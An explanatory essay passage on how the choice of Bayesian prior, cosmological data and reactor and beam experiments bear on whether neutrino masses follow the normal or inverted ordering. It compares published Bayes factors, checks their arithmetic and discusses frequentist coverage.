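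If the lightest mass is zero, the normal ordering has masses of about 0, 0.009 and 0.050 eV, which add up to 0.059 eV. The inverted ordering has two masses near 0.050 eV, so its sum is at least 0.099 eV. Cosmologists can limit the sum because neutrinos left over from the early universe moved too fast to clump together. The heavier they are, the more they smooth out the distribution of matter. A sum below 0.099 eV would rule out the inverted ordering, but a larger sum would be consistent with either ordering, because the lightest mass could be well above zero.

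### A stick under a cloth

Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, found odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering, although the cosmological limit at the time, 0.13 eV, allowed both orderings. They compare the problem to working out whether a thin stick under a wide cloth is vertical or horizontal. Someone pulls the cloth off sideways, and the stick is still hidden when the remaining covered area is twice as wide as the stick is long. A vertical stick could be anywhere across that width, but a horizontal one has only half as much room, so the odds are already 2 to 1 that the stick is vertical.

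Bayesians call this a prior-volume effect. A hypothesis loses support when the data exclude most of the possibilities it allowed, even if the remaining ones fit perfectly. The size of the effect depends on how the prior distributes probability over those possibilities.

Simpson and colleagues treated the three masses as draws from the same bell curve over the logarithm of the mass, and averaged over its unknown centre and width. They argued that before anyone had measured oscillations, each mass was uncertain by many orders of magnitude. They also wanted a prior that didn't depend on whether people measure mass in electronvolts or kilograms, the same requirement that led to a logarithmic prior for the cubes.

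This prior strongly disfavours the inverted ordering. If the lightest mass is negligible, the oscillation data they used determine the middle mass to within about 1.2% in the normal ordering, but to within about 0.036% in the inverted ordering, where the middle mass must be very close to the heaviest. A logarithmic prior gives equal probability to equal percentage ranges, so the normal ordering has about 33 times as much prior probability in the region that fits the data. A prior that is uniform in the masses reduces this advantage to a factor of about 6, and one that is uniform in the differences between squared masses removes it.

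Within days, eight physicists replied in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* (Schwetz, Freese and colleagues, 2017). They argued that almost all of the 42 to 1 odds came from the prior. Other Bayesian analyses had started with even odds before adding the cosmological data, and had ended up between about 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Schwetz and colleagues granted that a logarithmic prior has some appeal, since the masses of other particles are spread over many orders of magnitude. But they thought that Simpson and colleagues had mixed the question of the ordering with an assumption about how masses are distributed.

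A subjective Bayesian need not see a mistake here. Someone who believes that the masses have a common origin and could be of any magnitude should regard two nearly equal masses as a surprising coincidence, and so favour the normal ordering. But this belief needs its own defence, and readers who don't share it have no reason to accept the odds of 42 to 1.

### A reference prior for the masses

Heavens and Sellentin (2018), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of neutrino masses and hierarchy*, tried to remove the personal choice by using a reference prior, the kind that Bernardo and Berger designed to give the data as much influence as possible. For these experiments, the prior is uniform over the sum of the masses and the two differences between squared masses. The analysis gave odds of 5.1 to 1, which they called inconclusive.

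This result is easy to reproduce. They represented the cosmological data by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 eV. The area under the curve above 0.059 eV is about 3.3 times the area above 0.099 eV. The oscillation data favoured the normal ordering by a factor of 1.5, which brings the odds to about 5 to 1.

Translated into individual masses, the prior's density is proportional to

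$$m_L m_M + m_L m_H + m_M m_H,$$

where the letters stand for the lightest, middle and heaviest mass. It therefore gives heavy neutrinos much more probability than light ones. Heavens and Sellentin explain that this reflects what the experiments can detect, since heavy neutrinos are easier to notice. That is a sensible reason for using the prior to report results. As a description of what anyone believed about neutrinos, it would be peculiar.

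### The same odds, with opposite verdicts

Two papers from 2022 appeared to contradict each other. Jimenez, Pena-Garay and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy*, applied both the 2017 prior and the reference prior to newer data and found odds above 140 to 1 with each, which they called "decisive". Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, compared five priors and found "no conclusive evidence". They gave 2.7σ as the most robust result.

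But Gariazzo and colleagues obtained that figure by converting a Bayesian probability into standard deviations. Converting it back gives odds of about 143 to 1. The two groups therefore found almost the same odds but described them differently. Jimenez and colleagues used a scale on which anything above 100 to 1 is decisive, while Gariazzo and colleagues followed particle physicists, who expect much higher odds before they consider a question settled.

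They did disagree about the priors that gave higher odds. Gariazzo and colleagues found that the choice of prior could change the Bayes factor by a factor of up to 33, and that the 2017 prior gave the equivalent of 3.7σ. They also tested whether each prior gave the two orderings equal odds before any data. They drew three masses at random and counted how often the larger gap between squared masses lay above the middle mass, as it does in the normal ordering. This happened 1.6 times as often as the reverse when the masses were drawn evenly over a range, 2.7 times as often when their logarithms were drawn evenly, and 16 times as often when the logarithms were drawn from one very wide bell curve. They recommended priors that give even odds in this test.

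The choice of oscillation data mattered about as much as the choice of prior. Physicists measure how well a hypothesis fits the data with a quantity called $\chi^2$, which is smaller for better fits. A difference of $\Delta\chi^2$ between two hypotheses corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^{\Delta\chi^2/2}$. Jimenez and colleagues used a difference of 7 in favour of the normal ordering, which multiplies its odds by 33. Without data on atmospheric neutrinos from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, the difference was 2.6 and the factor only 3.7, which would reduce odds of 140 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

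### Decisive evidence in 2026

By 2026 the cosmological limit was much tighter. In *From Evidence to Evident*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) combined a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) with the Planck satellite's observations of the cosmic microwave background. Under the standard cosmological model, these data give a 95% upper limit of 0.0642 eV on the sum of the masses, well below the inverted ordering's minimum. The paper reports a Bayes factor above 460 for the normal ordering even with the reference prior, and above 40 if the density of dark energy may change in a way the standard model doesn't allow.

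To find out which feature of the prior matters most, they compared the four priors that result from combining two choices. The first is whether to use the mass or its logarithm. The second is whether to treat the masses as draws from a common distribution with unknown centre and width, or to fix the prior density directly.

| Bayes factor for normal ordering | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|
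| Draws from a common distribution | 11,000 | 2,300 |
| Fixed density | 11,000 | 510 |

The 2017 prior is at the top left and the reference prior at the bottom right. On average, choosing the logarithm multiplies the Bayes factor by about 10, while choosing a common distribution only doubles it. All four results are above 100, so people can now agree about the ordering even if they choose different priors.

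However, the 510 also includes evidence from outside cosmology, a difference of 9.4 in $\chi^2$ from a global fit to oscillation experiments. The paper gives the corresponding factor as about 21, but $e^{9.4/2}$ is about 110. A factor of 21 would require a difference of about 6.1. Cosmology and the prior together contributed a factor of only about 5 if the calculation used 110, or about 24 if it used 21.

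We can also calculate the cosmological part separately. Jimenez and colleagues describe the DESI and Planck result by a bell curve centred on −0.036 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV, cut off at zero. Under the reference prior, the ratio of the area above 0.059 eV to the area above 0.099 eV is about 16. Multiplying by 110 gives a Bayes factor of about 1,800, and multiplying by 21 gives about 340. Neither is very close to 510, but all three favour the normal ordering by more than 100 to 1. The arithmetic undermines the phrase "decisive cosmological evidence" in the paper's subtitle, because on the scale the paper uses, 16 is strong evidence but not decisive, while an oscillation factor of 110 would be decisive without any cosmology.

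If the analysis allows dark energy to vary, the centre of the curve rises to 0.032 eV and its standard deviation to 0.051 eV. The cosmological factor then falls from about 16 to about 3, and most of the remaining preference comes from oscillations.

Jimenez and colleagues also compared how well the two priors predicted the data, and found odds of 4,700 to 1 in favor of the 2017 prior over the reference prior. These odds depend heavily on an arbitrary limit, the largest mass that the priors allow. When they doubled it from 0.5 to 1 eV, the odds rose to about 140,000 to 1, because the reference prior puts most of its probability near the top of the range, and doubling the limit spreads that probability about 32 times as thinly. The reference prior was never meant as a prediction about masses, so it seems unfair to score it as one.

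### A mass below zero

No neutrino has a negative mass. The curve peaks below zero because the data show less smoothing, and less of the other effects of neutrino mass, than we would expect even if neutrinos were massless. The peak is extrapolated from the part of the curve above zero. This is legitimate because, as Heavens and Sellentin point out, an estimate of the sum of the masses need not be positive, just as a noisy scale can show a small negative weight when it is empty.

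The smallest sum of the neutrino masses that the normal ordering allows is 2.2 standard deviations above the peak, and the smallest that the inverted ordering allows is 3.1 above it. Both orderings therefore fit the cosmological data rather badly, and a Bayes factor can't show this, as Cousins noted of similar cases.

Frequentists can avoid the choice of prior by using a profile likelihood. For each possible sum of masses, they adjust every other unknown quantity, such as the density of dark matter, to fit the data as well as possible, and then compare the best fits. A Bayesian averages over the other quantities instead, so a value can gain support because many combinations of them fit the data fairly well. The profile likelihood does not depend on how many combinations there are, so it would show none of the 33-fold advantage that the logarithmic prior gave to the normal ordering.

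For the DESI and Planck data, Jimenez and colleagues found that the two methods give almost the same curve. The data are about 12 times as likely under the best fit with the normal ordering as under the best fit with the inverted one, close to the factor of 16 from averaging. Prior volume therefore explains little of the cosmological preference for the normal ordering under the reference prior, though it does explain why logarithmic priors give results about 20 times higher.

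A frequentist still has to ask how often such data would occur. If the bell curve describes the errors correctly and the true sum is 0.059 eV, an estimate of −0.036 eV or lower has a probability of about 1.4%. If the true sum is 0.099 eV, the probability is about 0.085%. The CLs method from collider physics divides the second probability by the first, which gives about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, this method would not quite exclude the inverted ordering on the cosmological data alone.

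### Reactors and beams

Experiments on Earth can test the ordering without assuming anything about dark energy. The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), in southern China, detects antineutrinos from nuclear reactors about 52.5 km away. Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO*, analysed 8,294 candidate events from 207 days of data. JUNO's data alone could not yet determine the larger difference between squared masses because several values fitted almost equally well, so the researchers used data from Daya Bay, an earlier reactor experiment, to choose among them. The combined reactor data showed almost no preference for either ordering.

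The preference appeared once the analysis also included experiments that send beams of muon neutrinos through the ground. Reactor and beam experiments measure slightly different averages of the gaps between squared masses. Their results should agree if physicists assume the correct ordering when interpreting them, and differ by a few percent if they assume the wrong one. The results agreed better under the normal ordering, with $\Delta\chi^2 = 4.86$.

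Adam and colleagues analysed this result in both ways. For the frequentist analysis they simulated many experiments under each ordering. If the inverted ordering were true, at most about 2% of experiments would favour the normal ordering this strongly, which is a significance of at least 2.1σ. The Bayesian analysis gave a Bayes factor of 10.18, so someone who started with even odds should now be 91% confident in the normal ordering and 9% in the inverted one. The 2% is a p-value and the 9% is a degree of belief, so they don't conflict.

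The prior has little effect on this Bayes factor. The likelihood ratio for a difference of 4.86 is about 11.4, close to 10.18, because the important quantities already have fairly precise measurements and both orderings have similar room to fit them. The result also offers a way around the disputed factor in the 2026 cosmological paper. Multiplying JUNO's 10.18 by the cosmological factor of 16 gives odds of about 160 to 1 for the normal ordering, or about 30 to 1 if dark energy may vary. (Multiplying JUNO's result by the full Bayes factor of 510 would count some of the oscillation data twice.)

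In *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, Machado and Pinheiro (2026) examined the beam experiments one at a time. Using the CLs method, they found that the combined data disfavour the inverted ordering at 1.9σ. But the two most precise beam experiments favour opposite orderings. NOvA, in the United States, disfavours the inverted ordering at 1.4σ when combined with reactor data, while T2K, in Japan, disfavours the normal ordering at 0.8σ.

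The best-fit mass differences from NOvA and T2K are about 3.5% apart. This gap is only about one standard deviation and could easily be chance, but it is as large as the effect that distinguishes the orderings. Machado and Pinheiro moved each experiment's result to match the other's. If T2K had agreed with NOvA, the combined data from these two experiments and the reactors would have rejected the inverted ordering at 1.8σ. If NOvA had agreed with T2K, the same combination would have rejected the normal ordering at 1.7σ. A joint analysis by the two beam experiments was also inconclusive. The 2026 review *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* reports that it gave a Bayes factor of 1.3 for the inverted ordering, and that adding another reactor measurement changed this to a weak preference for the normal ordering.

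More data from JUNO alone won't settle the matter. Machado and Pinheiro calculate that even a perfect reactor measurement would raise the rejection of the inverted ordering to only about 2.9σ, because the beam experiments' errors would remain. To reduce those errors, physicists need a better understanding of how neutrinos interact with atomic nuclei, which they rely on to work out each neutrino's energy.

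### Coverage with one sky

JUNO's error rates are fairly easy to interpret because the same detector can repeat the measurement. Its reactors keep producing antineutrinos, and another 207 days of data would give slightly different counts. The simulations matter because the usual shortcut for converting $\chi^2$ differences into probabilities, Samuel Wilks's theorem, requires a likelihood with a single smooth peak. JUNO's has several, and a chance fluctuation can move the best fit from one to another. For example, Machado and Pinheiro measured how much the reactor, beam and atmospheric data disagree under the inverted ordering. The square root of the $\chi^2$ difference gives a conflict of 3.1σ, but simulations give only 1.8σ.

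Cosmologists have only one universe to observe. In 2022 Jimenez and colleagues wrote that "we cannot perform experiments; we only observe the sky", and concluded that Bayesian statistics is the most natural choice. This seems to be a problem for a frequentist who defines probability by actual repetitions, because a new telescope can repeat the measurement and reduce the instrument's errors, but it still observes the same arrangement of galaxies.

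A frequentist method can still have coverage if the repetitions are imagined. Cosmologists can use a model to simulate thousands of skies with a known sum of neutrino masses, analyse each as if it were the real one, and count how many of the resulting intervals contain the true sum. The 1.4% calculated above is likewise the share of imagined skies with a true sum of 0.059 eV that would give an estimate as low as the one from our sky.

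This makes coverage a property of the method and the model together. Coverage helps identify methods that give misleading intervals near zero, and a Bayesian can value it for that reason. But it provides no evidence that the model describes the real sky, and if the model is wrong, the actual error rate may be quite different. Collider physicists also rely on simulations, but they can run the collider again to collect more data.

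Bayesians who use a reference prior also need imaginary repetitions, because that prior is defined in terms of an endlessly repeated experiment. For cosmology, that again means a series of skies that nobody will observe. A subjective Bayesian doesn't need this series. The ordering also has no frequency, since it is the same everywhere, so the 91% can only be a degree of belief and not the share of universes with the normal ordering.

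### Disputes about priors and disputes about models

Better data have made the choice of prior less important in practice, without settling the dispute over the logarithm. In 2018 a reader had to choose between 5 to 1 and 42 to 1, and the choice determined whether the evidence seemed worth mentioning. In 2026 the results range from about 500 to 1 up to 11,000 to 1, and any of them would make someone who started with roughly even odds confident of the normal ordering. Different priors still give very different results. The highest result was 33 times the lowest in 2022 and about 22 times the lowest in 2026, though the two papers compared different sets of priors.

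The remaining disagreements mostly concern the models. The cosmological limit depends on a model of how the universe expanded and how matter clumped together. Gariazzo and colleagues had warned in 2022 that allowing for curved space, varying dark energy or modified gravity could loosen the limit by a factor of a few. They also described an anomaly in the Planck data, which show more distortion by gravity than the standard model predicts. Very light neutrinos increase this distortion, so the anomaly may push the estimated mass down for reasons unrelated to neutrinos. A peak at −0.036 eV could be a fluctuation or a sign that part of the model is wrong.

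No choice of prior over the three masses can correct such an error. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to different cosmological models and average over them, but would first have to include the right one. Jimenez and colleagues accept the DESI limit at face value and test one alternative. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the priors, but their conclusion still depends on cosmology, and the agreement among four priors can't reveal that dependence.

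The planned DUNE experiment in the United States should provide a more independent test. It will send neutrinos through so much rock that the two orderings predict clearly different numbers of electron neutrinos at the far end. According to Machado and Pinheiro, DUNE will determine the ordering without comparing mass differences to a precision of a few percent, and it requires no assumption about dark energy.
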